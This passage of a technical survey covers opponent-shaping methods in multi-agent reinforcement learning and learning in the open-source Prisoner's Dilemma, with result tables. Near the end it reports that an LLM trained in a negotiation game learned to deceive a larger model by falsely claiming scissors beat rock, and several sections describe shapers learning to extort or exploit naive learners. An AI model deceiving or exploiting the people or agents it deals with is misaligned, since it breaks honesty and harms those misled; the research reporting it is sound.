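
Neither method needs much less information than LOLA. A COLA player must know the opponent's parameters and payoffs, and it assumes that the opponent uses COLA with the same η, whereas LOLA assumes a naive opponent. Even when both players use COLA with the same η, their updates may not be consistent with each other, because the consistency condition can have several solutions. The tandem game has two linear solutions at η = 1, so players trained separately could learn different ones. In practice, Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs gave similar functions.

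A POLA player needs the opponent's payoffs and a simulator, and still predicts that the opponent will ignore shaping. It can, however, fit a model of the opponent's behaviour without needing to know how the opponent's policy is parameterised. Zhao and colleagues did this using 400,000 observed episodes between updates. With the fitted model, players cooperated about as reliably as with the true parameters in the repeated dilemma, and slightly less reliably in the Coin Game.

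Nobody has yet shown a method with both corrections in these experiments. COLA's consistency condition uses ordinary gradients, so it depends on parameterisation, and two POLA players still model each other incorrectly.

### Changing the objective instead

Qiao and colleagues take a different approach with preference-based opponent shaping. Player 1 maximises V¹ + c₁V² and adjusts the weight c₁, which represents goodwill towards player 2, during training. Player 2 does the same with c₂. Both use SOS on the new objectives.

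Pairs of these players earned about 0.25 each in the tandem game, the best equal split, and 3.99 each in the Stag Hunt, where LOLA and SOS players got 0.90. In 5,000 random games they averaged 2.84, compared with 2.59 for LOLA and a benchmark of 3.50.

These results provide little evidence on whether self-interested players can learn to cooperate, because when c₁c₂ = 1 and both weights are positive, the two objectives are proportional and the players want the same thing. The method also starts by assuming that the other player will match any change in goodwill one for one, which is plausible only if that player uses the same method. The advantage mostly disappeared against other learners. LOLA exploited the method in the tandem game, and the Stag Hunt ended with both players hunting hares. Against competitive gradient descent in the repeated dilemma, c₁ turned negative and the outcome was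 poor.

### Recent theory

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises the shaping term by proving that a player can differentiate through any internal state of the opponent that changes smoothly with the player's own behaviour. LOLA uses the opponent's parameters as that state. A player could instead use the opponent's beliefs, which have far fewer dimensions and a known update formula, if it can assume that the opponent forms beliefs according to that formula.

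*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses convergence in the game with payoffs xy and −xy when only one player shapes the other. With a step size of 0.1, two naive learners spiral outwards by about 0.5 per cent per step. If one player shapes the other, they spiral inwards at about the same rate. The extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step and then use the gradient at that point, converges almost as fast and gives neither player a special role. Because the game is zero-sum, the result concerns stability, not cooperation.

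Convergence proofs for games with several equilibria usually apply only once the players are close to one of them. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) therefore studies whether opponent-aware updates make players more likely to enter the region from which learning leads to a chosen equilibrium. Its main experiments use the Stag Hunt and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with simple tabular policies, which let researchers inspect those regions directly. The paper treats its tests with neural networks as preliminary.

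## Shaping without the opponent's gradients, from M-FOS to language models

COLA and POLA calculate how the opponent's next update depends on the player's own policy, which requires a formula for that update. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced a method without this requirement, M-FOS, in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as the environment of an outer learning problem. The player learns by trial and error how its current behaviour affects what the opponent does many updates later, whereas LOLA accounts for only the next update or the next few.

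### Learning as an outer game

In M-FOS, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the inner game. Each move in the outer game is the choice of a policy for one inner game, and the reward is the return from that inner game. An outer game runs as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies and play an inner game.
2. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, whatever that is.
3. The M-FOS player's outer policy, a neural network, takes in both players' last policies and outputs the player's next one.
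4. The players repeat this for 100 inner games.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the outer policy to raise the player's total return over all 100.

Lu and colleagues tried training the player with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy, and with a genetic algorithm, which randomly varies many copies of the network and keeps the best. Neither algorithm differentiates through the opponent's learning, so the player does not need to know the opponent's payoffs, learning rule or step size. The player did observe the opponent's five probabilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only the record of play in the Coin Game.

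The drawback is that the outer policy has to go through the opponent's learning from the beginning repeatedly, in batches of thousands, before it can steer that learning well. This is easy in a simulation. If the opponent learns only once, outside the experimenter's control, the outer policy would have to practice on a good replica instead.

The table gives normalised returns with LOLA's payoffs. The cooperation rates follow from the returns by the same calculation as for second-order LOLA.

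| M-FOS against | M-FOS return | Opponent's return | M-FOS cooperates | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | 99% | 99% |

LOLA scores only −1.30 against the same naive learner. M-FOS does much better because it first plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between partial and full defection. The naive learner's gradient steps are too small to reach the best reply before the policy changes again, so it ends up with less than the −2 it could have got by always defecting.

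The result against LOLA shows that a search beyond gradient-based rules, which Foerster and colleagues left to future work, can find a way to exploit LOLA. But Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and their main results give the better of the two for each opponent. The appendix shows that only the genetic algorithm found the exploit. With PPO, the two agents cooperated, and M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. M-FOS had also trained specifically against LOLA. Without that training, it barely outscored LOLA in the later tournament by Lee and colleagues.

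In Chicken, the player that commits first has the advantage, and M-FOS lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. After its first update, LOLA goes straight, which leaves M-FOS little choice but to swerve. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

### Extortion

Unlike exploiting slow learning, which works only while the opponent lags behind, extortion works even against an opponent that always finds its best reply. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's discovery that a memory-one player in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

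The proof is short if there is no discounting. Let p list player 1's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, and let v list the long-run share of rounds with each outcome. Player 1 cooperates in a share v·(1, 1, 0, 0) of rounds. Its share of cooperation in the following rounds is v·p. Over a long game these two shares are equal, so

v·[p − (1, 1, 0, 0)] = 0

Player 1 can now choose p so that the bracket is a combination of the two players' payoffs:

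p − (1, 1, 0, 0) = φ[(r¹ + 2) − χ(r² + 2)]

Here r¹ = (−1, −3, 0, −2) and r² = (−1, 0, −3, −2) are the payoffs, −2 is the payoff for mutual defection, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging both sides over v gives

V¹ + 2 = χ(V² + 2)

where V¹ and V² are average payoffs per round. Player 1's gain over mutual defection is always χ times player 2's. The number χ is the extortion factor, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that χ = 1 corresponds to tit-for-tat.

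With χ = 3 and φ = 1/7, player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 cooperates and never after player 2 defects. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1's average payoff is −0.71 and player 2's is −1.57. Player 2 cannot do better, because cooperating less lowers both payoffs. As χ grows, player 1's probability of cooperating after player 2 cooperates falls towards 1/2, the value LOLA settled at when it extorted a naive learner in the reduced game.

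To see whether M-FOS learns this, Lu and colleagues gave it an opponent that could observe its next policy and calculate a near-optimal reply before playing, so M-FOS could no longer exploit slow adaptation. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. When they plotted the payoffs the two players could receive under M-FOS's policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. They believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover Press–Dyson extortion. Extortion alone cannot explain its high scores against naive learners, because no extortioner can hold an opponent below −2.

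People also give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which refuse to give in to extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation.

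### Memory within and across episodes

M-FOS is hard to train in larger games because it uses one network to play the inner game and another to direct the first. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) identifies two things these networks have to remember. *History* is what has happened in the current episode, which a player needs to reward or punish the opponent's moves. *Context* is what has happened over earlier episodes, which shows how the opponent is learning.

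Their method, Shaper, stores both in a single recurrent network. The opponent updates its policy after each episode, but Shaper keeps its network's internal memory from one episode to the next and clears it only after a series of episodes, called a trial. An evolutionary search updates Shaper's weights only between trials, to maximise the total reward per trial.

Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a similar method whose policy takes at most the last round as input. All three methods faced naive learners trained with PPO. The last two columns come from a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, described below, and give rewards per episode instead of per round.

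| Method | Dilemma: shaper | Dilemma: naive learner | Matching pennies: shaper | Grid: shaper | Grid: naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Given LOLA's payoffs, Shaper's result in the ordinary dilemma implies that the naive learner almost always cooperated, while Shaper cooperated about a tenth of the time. The matching pennies column shows why memory matters. A fixed policy cannot win that game for long because the opponent learns to counter it, so a shaper has to keep changing its policy as the opponent adapts.

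Khan and colleagues also tested context directly by making the opponent stop learning after two episodes. The best response is then to stop shaping the opponent and exploit its final policy. Shaper did this and averaged −0.8, while a version without context played as before and averaged −1.25. Context is not always necessary. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, wiping the memory between episodes cut the score from 0.5 to 0. With 100 rounds it made no difference, because the player could work out the opponent's current policy within the episode.

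Their Coin Game results raise doubts about whether the game is a good test of shaping. The Good Shepherd scored 5.4 and Shaper only 4.6. A player can reciprocate in the Coin Game without remembering anything, because the positions on the grid often show who has just taken which coin. A well-trained player can also get a high score without steering its opponent, by reaching every coin before a beginner does, so that the beginner never learns.

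### When shapers cooperate and when they exploit

An outer policy's objective, like LOLA's, does not favour an equal split, and M-FOS and Shaper both took far more than an equal share from naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners but learning to reciprocate when it trains with another M-FOS player.

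The algebra of extortion suggests why two shapers might do better than a shaper and a victim. If each player demands χ times the other's gain, with χ above 1, both demands can be met only when both gains are zero, which leaves the players in mutual defection. Each therefore has a reason to look for a strategy that scores higher, such as tit-for-tat.

But two M-FOS players also have to find it. Each treats the other's outer policy as fixed, so both are naive learners in the outer game and the original problem recurs there. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. They therefore train each M-FOS player against only naive learners at first, then slowly raise the share of matches against another M-FOS player to 100 per cent. The −1.01 comes from players trained this way, so it does not show that two shapers would cooperate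 from every starting point.

Khan and colleagues trained shapers separately against naive learners, then had them play one another in the grid dilemma with their weights fixed. Two Shaper players scored 16.5 each, three times what two naive learners score, but their combined score was lower than that of Shaper and a naive learner. Shaper and M-FOS both did badly against each other, scoring 7.3 and 5.1.

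Results depend on the game as well as the opponent. In the grid version, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix a player holds sets its probability of cooperating when the two interact. All three shapers made both players better off in this game, and with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd the naive learner scored higher than the shaper. Shaper improved both players' results partly by picking up the defect tokens early, which left its opponent mostly cooperate tokens to learn with. This mechanism differs from reciprocity and has no equivalent in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

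Meulemans and colleagues tackle the outer problem with a policy gradient that needs no higher-order derivatives. Their players use networks with a long memory, so each can infer from the record of play how the other is learning.

### Shaping through the opponent's action values

A player can also avoid modelling the opponent's learning altogether. *LOQA* assumes that the opponent already chooses well by its own lights, taking an action more often the higher the return it expects from it:

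π̂²(b|s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′)

Q²(s, b) is player 2's expected return after taking action b in state s, and the sum runs over all its actions b′. This return depends on how player 1 responds, so player 1 can differentiate the model with respect to its own parameters. If player 1 starts to defect after player 2 defects, player 2's expected return from defecting falls, and the model predicts fewer defections.

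LOQA adds this effect to the ordinary policy gradient:

A¹ₜ [∇₁ log π¹(aₜ|sₜ) + ∇₁ log π̂²(bₜ|sₜ)]

The advantage A¹ₜ measures how much better round t turned out for player 1 than player 1 expected in that state. The first term makes player 1's own successful actions more likely. The second changes player 1's behaviour so that player 2 has an incentive to repeat the moves that benefited player 1. For this, player 1 needs to know player 2's payoffs or action values, but not player 2's learning rule or step size.

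In the Coin Game, LOQA players earned 0.30 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for players who always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 per step to an opponent that took every coin. Training took about two hours, while POLA took eight. On grids up to 6 × 6, all three LOQA runs met a strict standard for cooperating with each other and resisting exploitation, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because POLA and M-FOS kept their published settings on every grid and LOQA got a larger batch.

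LOQA also learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, once both players always cooperate, they no longer see defections, and further training makes them less likely to retaliate.

#### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's extra term to a simple product. Player 1 can influence the value of player 2's move in round k only through what player 1 does afterwards. Each later action by player 1 raises that value if it is good for player 2 and lowers it if it is bad. Collecting everything that applies to one action by player 1, in round t, gives a modified advantage:

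A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

The sum covers the rounds before t, and β sets the strength of shaping. Player 1 replaces A¹ₜ with A*ₜ in an otherwise ordinary policy gradient.

The added term teaches player 1 to reciprocate. When player 1 has recently done better than expected, the term rewards actions that help player 2 and penalises those that hurt it. When player 1 has done worse than expected, the term does the reverse.

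A direct calculation shows how close this is to tit-for-tat. Suppose both players have chosen by coin toss, with LOLA's payoffs, γ = 0.96 and β = 2. If player 1 cooperates in the second round, it gets half a point less than from its average action and player 2 gets one point more, so A¹ₜ = −0.5 and A²ₜ = 1 on average.

| First round | Player 1's advantage in it | Added term for cooperating | Modified advantage of cooperating |
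|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.92 | +0.42 |
| CD | −1.5 | −2.76 | −3.26 |
| DC | +1.5 | +2.76 | +2.26 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.92 | −1.42 |

Player 1 therefore learns tit-for-tat's reply to each of the four outcomes. No rounds come before the first, so cooperating there keeps its advantage of −0.5 until the other player begins to reciprocate. With a small β, cooperating after CC would not be advantageous either.

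Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from one factor, and that LOLA's can also be written with products of advantages under a restrictive assumption about how the opponent stores its policy. They also prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment preserves equilibria, whereas LOLA does not in the tandem game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so preserving equilibria does not guarantee cooperation.

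In experiments with ten seeds, players with full memory learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also used Commons Harvest, a game where seven players pick apples that grow back only if others remain nearby. Five copies of their player, facing two exploitative players, earned a normalised score of 1.63, while the best alternative earned 0.94. Following a contest rule, the researchers selected the best of ten training runs, so the score is weak evidence of reliability.

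With more than two players, the method multiplies player 1's past advantages by the sum of the other players' current advantages. Because the same factor applies to all the other players, player 1 cannot punish only the one who caused its loss.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. By default, it models five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each company decides how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and this spending also protects the other companies.

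They first found that the standard simulation is hardly a social dilemma. Even investors who cared almost only about companies' environmental records barely changed the outcome. A dilemma requires that climate spending pays for the companies as a group but not for the company that spends, and at the default settings this spending reduced risk too little for that. The researchers created a dilemma by making the spending 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, with or without rewards for environmental records, while spending less on reducing risk. The original constants were calibrated to climate targets, so a result that needs a factor of 70 is better evidence about the algorithm than about investment policy.

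### Shaping by language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the outer-game approach to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, writes Shaper's two kinds of memory into the prompt as the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial. The model then outputs a single token as its action. The players update on the same schedule as in Shaper's training, with five episodes of 20 rounds in each trial.

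Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small open model, and were trained with PPO. After training, each pair played 100 games. The scores below are per-round averages over five seeds for the shaping runs and five or ten for the pairs of naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
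| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Modified Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper took nearly everything. The opponent earned only about 0.1 when it could have earned 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by defecting. The result held whether the opponent initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. A naive learner given a fuller record of play, but not the longer training horizon, did not achieve the same result, so the longer horizon was necessary.

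It is less clear how long the exploitation would last. The scores measure the pair of policies at the end of training, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged over all of the opponent's learning. The opponent may be passive because it almost always cooperates, and so gets little evidence that defecting would score higher.

The two cooperative results have different causes. In the modified dilemma, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led a self-interested opponent to cooperate, but the shaper itself no longer faced a dilemma. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs was not a good substitute, because at equilibrium the shaper would then cooperate and the opponent would defect. The Stag Hunt payoffs needed no change, since hunting the stag together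 is already best for both players. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted the stag.

All these experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained models against current and earlier versions of themselves. With ordinary reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers disguised the actions as A and B, the models were fairly cooperative at first but lost that cooperation through training.

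Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters. LOLA would be impractical at this size because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models earned 2.96 per round when playing each other, compared with 1.0 when β was zero.

They also devised Trust-and-Split, a game in which the players talk. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players send one message each and then propose how to divide the coins. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let the coins go to whoever values them more. The average rewards per round over eight seeds were as follows.

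| Player | Opponent | Player's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy | itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The greedy players had trained on their own rewards and the cooperative ones on the sum of both players' rewards. Advantage Alignment lost little to the greedy players but took some advantage of the cooperative ones, which do not retaliate. It resembles M-FOS and Shaper in this respect, though its exploitation was much milder.

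Piche and colleagues then froze the trained models and had a new model learn against them, and it learned to cooperate. Advantage Alignment had shaped its opponents during training, but the resulting fixed policy still made cooperation the best reply. In the same test against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, the new model learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

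Training is still unreliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment seeds ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed output. Training also requires access to each player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, by the other player, although the finished model needs neither.

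## Learning to cooperate in the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can learn to cooperate because each can respond to the other's defections in later rounds. In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, they meet only once, but each player is a program that can read or run the other's code before it moves. A program can therefore cooperate on the condition that the other does. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Hutter found that LOLA and SOS players can learn such an equilibrium, while naive learners cannot.

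### Cooperating with copies

In a program game, players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

Hutter used these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A defects** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises the other player's by 30. The gain is three times the loss, compared with twice the loss in LOLA's usual game.

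The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 30 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 10, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz used programs of this kind in 2004 to prove a folk theorem for program games. Like the repeated game, this game has many equilibria, including mutual defection, so equilibrium analysis alone does not determine where two learners will end up.

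CliqueBot is fragile because it responds to how a program is written rather than what it does. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if one had an extra space, or if one wrote the same test the other way round, as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". He also recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

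CliqueBot is also a poor target for gradual learning. It treats a nearly identical program the same as a completely different one, so a learner gains nothing by moving closer to the right program until it matches it exactly.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Seeing part of the other player's program therefore helps only if that part constrains the program's behaviour.

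### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A more robust program could try to prove that its opponent will cooperate. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which Critch and colleagues designed, searches all proofs up to length k for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

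Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length, k, is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of P exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove P.

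*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) developed a general theory of programs that search for proofs about their opponents, with no limit on proof length. In a note added in 2021, Barasz and colleagues wrote that versions of their results with limited proof length had yet to be proved. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify many outcomes between particular programs with such limits.

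Proof-based programs are hard to use in practice. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent such as a large neural network.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy its move. But if two programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent plays against it and makes the same move.

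When two copies of the program meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The number of nested simulations averages (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 when ε = 0.01. The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it repeats that move, and so on outwards, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε.

εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)w against an opponent that cooperates with probability w. Under Hutter's payoffs, raising w from 0 to 1 therefore adds 30(1 − ε) to the opponent's payoff and subtracts 10, so cooperating is better for any ε below 2/3. The factor 1 − ε plays the same role as the discount factor γ did against tit-for-tat. Oesterheld also compares εGroundedFairBot to tit-for-tat, because it too starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's "last" move.

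Unlike CliqueBot, εGroundedFairBot responds the same way to any two programs that behave identically. It also works against programs that nobody can interpret. But it doesn't extend easily beyond two players. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program simulating two others with probability 1 − ε creates 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so for small ε the simulations multiply instead of ending. They solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Simulation-based programs can then reach any payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it to, including some equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem that are out of reach without the shared source.

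### Hutter's model

Oesterheld designed εGroundedFairBot by hand. Hutter set up a model in which two learners could discover it. Each player's policy consists of four probabilities:

- s, the probability of simulating the opponent
- c, the probability of cooperating if it does not simulate
- a, the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent cooperates
- b, the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent defects

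In these terms, εGroundedFairBot has s = 1 − ε, c = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. Hutter caps s at 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001, so the chain of simulations always ends. The players store the probabilities as logits and update them after every one-shot game.

If A and B cooperate with probabilities w_A and w_B, then

w_A = (1 − s)c + s(b + (a − b)w_B)

where s, c, a and b are A's. The first part covers the cases in which A does not simulate. In the rest, A cooperates with probability a if the simulated B cooperates and b if it defects. B has a matching equation with its own four probabilities. The cap on s ensures that the two equations have a single solution, so Hutter can calculate both cooperation rates without running any simulations.

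The following example uses a policy close to εGroundedFairBot, with s = c = a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. Two copies have the same cooperation rate w, so

w = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.095/0.145 ≈ 0.66

The table shows what different players would earn against this policy.

| Player facing the policy | Player cooperates | Policy cooperates | Player's payoff | Policy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
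| A copy | 66% | 66% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 95% | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Unconditional defector | 0% | 9.5% | 12.9 | 9.1 |

Two copies cooperate only two-thirds of the time because errors accumulate along the chain of simulations. The chain averages 19 simulations, and at each one the player has a 5 per cent chance of giving the wrong reply. A wrong reply passes along the chain until another cancels it.

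### Why naive learners lose cooperation

With Hutter's payoffs, A's expected payoff is

V_A = 10 + 30w_B − 10w_A

A can influence w_B only through w_A, because B responds only to what the simulated A does. If w_A rises by a small amount, w_B rises by k_B times that amount, where k_B = s(a − b), calculated with B's probabilities, measures how strongly B reciprocates. A's payoff changes with w_A at the rate 30k_B − 10, so a naive learner becomes more cooperative only if k_B exceeds 1/3. The repeated game has the same kind of threshold.

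Hutter's players start with all four probabilities close to 1/2, so a and b are nearly equal and k is close to zero. Both naive learners therefore begin by cooperating less and end up always defecting.

Starting the naive learners near the fair policy does not solve the problem. There, k is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, far above 1/3, so each learner adjusts its policy to cooperate more often. It can do this by raising a, b or c, or by lowering s, because it cooperates 95 per cent of the time when it does not simulate but only about 64 per cent when it does. Raising b and lowering s both make the learner reciprocate less. Raising a has the opposite effect, but a is already close to its maximum.

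A direct calculation shows how this begins. If both players take one naive step of size 1 from the policy in the example, their cooperation rate rises from 66 to 94 per cent, while k falls from 0.855 to about 0.78. Both move towards unconditional cooperation because it has a higher payoff against an opponent who reciprocates. But as each player reciprocates less, the other has less reason to cooperate, and once k falls below 1/3, defecting has the higher payoff.

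Hutter's experiment followed this course. In 100 runs, the players started with a, c and s near 95 per cent and b near 5 per cent. Naive learners cooperated at high rates at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. The decline was slow, probably because players who nearly always cooperate seldom see a simulated defection, so b has little effect on their payoffs.

LOLA players kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. A player who stops reciprocating teaches the other to defect, and the shaping term takes this into account, so it counteracts the drift away from reciprocating. The players' s stayed close to 1, but they became more forgiving than εGroundedFairBot, with b well above zero. Some forgiveness is useful because it stops a single simulated defection from setting off a chain of others.

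### What the opponent-shaping players learned

In the main experiments, all players started from random policies and took 1,000 learning steps, with 100 runs for each setting. Hutter used the exact forms of LOLA and SOS, with δ = 1 for each player and η ranging from 0.1 to 100.

When η was far below δ, LOLA players behaved like naive learners and defected. Mutual cooperation became more likely as η rose, and was almost certain near η = 3. At higher values it became less reliable but remained the most likely outcome. Pairs of SOS players, and mixed pairs of LOLA and SOS players, gave much the same results.

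Hutter describes the best value of η as about three times δ, but the experiments varied only η. The figure of three is also specific to this set-up, because the best value depends on the size of the payoffs. If all the payoffs were ten times smaller, the opponent's gradient would be too, and a player would need η = 30 to predict the same step. Hutter chose payoffs with large differences so that a player's influence on the opponent's next step would matter.

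With η = 1, the average payoff approached 30 but continued to fluctuate after 200 steps. Hutter interprets this to mean that the players were still trying to take advantage of each other. At the end of training, the player with the higher payoff in each pair averaged 29.19 (standard deviation 2.14) and the other averaged 28.74 (standard deviation 3.19). By the payoff formula, the players therefore cooperated about 95 per cent of the time, and their cooperation rates differed by only about one percentage point.

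The two players had similar payoffs but learned different policies, and neither policy was exactly εGroundedFairBot. Both players almost always cooperated when a simulation showed the other cooperating, which gave the other a reason to cooperate. The player with the higher payoff often defected when it did not simulate. The other player often chose its move without simulating, and often cooperated even after a simulated defection.

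Hutter suggests that this division of roles arises from the same drift that undermines naive learners. When both players are close to the fair policy, one player (A) gains by moving towards unconditional cooperation. B can then defect unpunished when it does not simulate. A's shaping term keeps A from moving so far that B would defect more generally. Small differences in the starting parameters decide which player takes which role.

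Hutter found similar results when the players learned memory-one policies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs and γ = 0.99. Mutual cooperation was again the most likely outcome for η between about 1 and 10. The two settings still differ. A memory-one policy can also respond to the player's own last move, which allows strategies such as Pavlov that have no counterpart in Hutter's one-shot model. Players in a repeated game receive a payoff in every round, whereas simulated moves earn nothing. Players in a repeated game also share one history, while two programs that simulate each other run separate chains of simulations, which can have different lengths.

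### Players with different opponent learning rates

Hutter also tested whether a player can gain by assuming a larger η than its opponent does. The table gives the final payoff of a LOLA player with the row's η against one with the column's η. Both players have δ = 1.

| | Opponent η = 1 | Opponent η = 3 | Opponent η = 10 | Opponent η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 28.80 | 29.55 | 29.50 | 29.71 |
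| **η = 3** | 29.37 | 29.79 | 29.08 | 29.58 |
| **η = 10** | 29.41 | 28.70 | 28.98 | 27.59 |
| **η = 30** | 29.14 | 29.59 | 27.99 | 23.89 |

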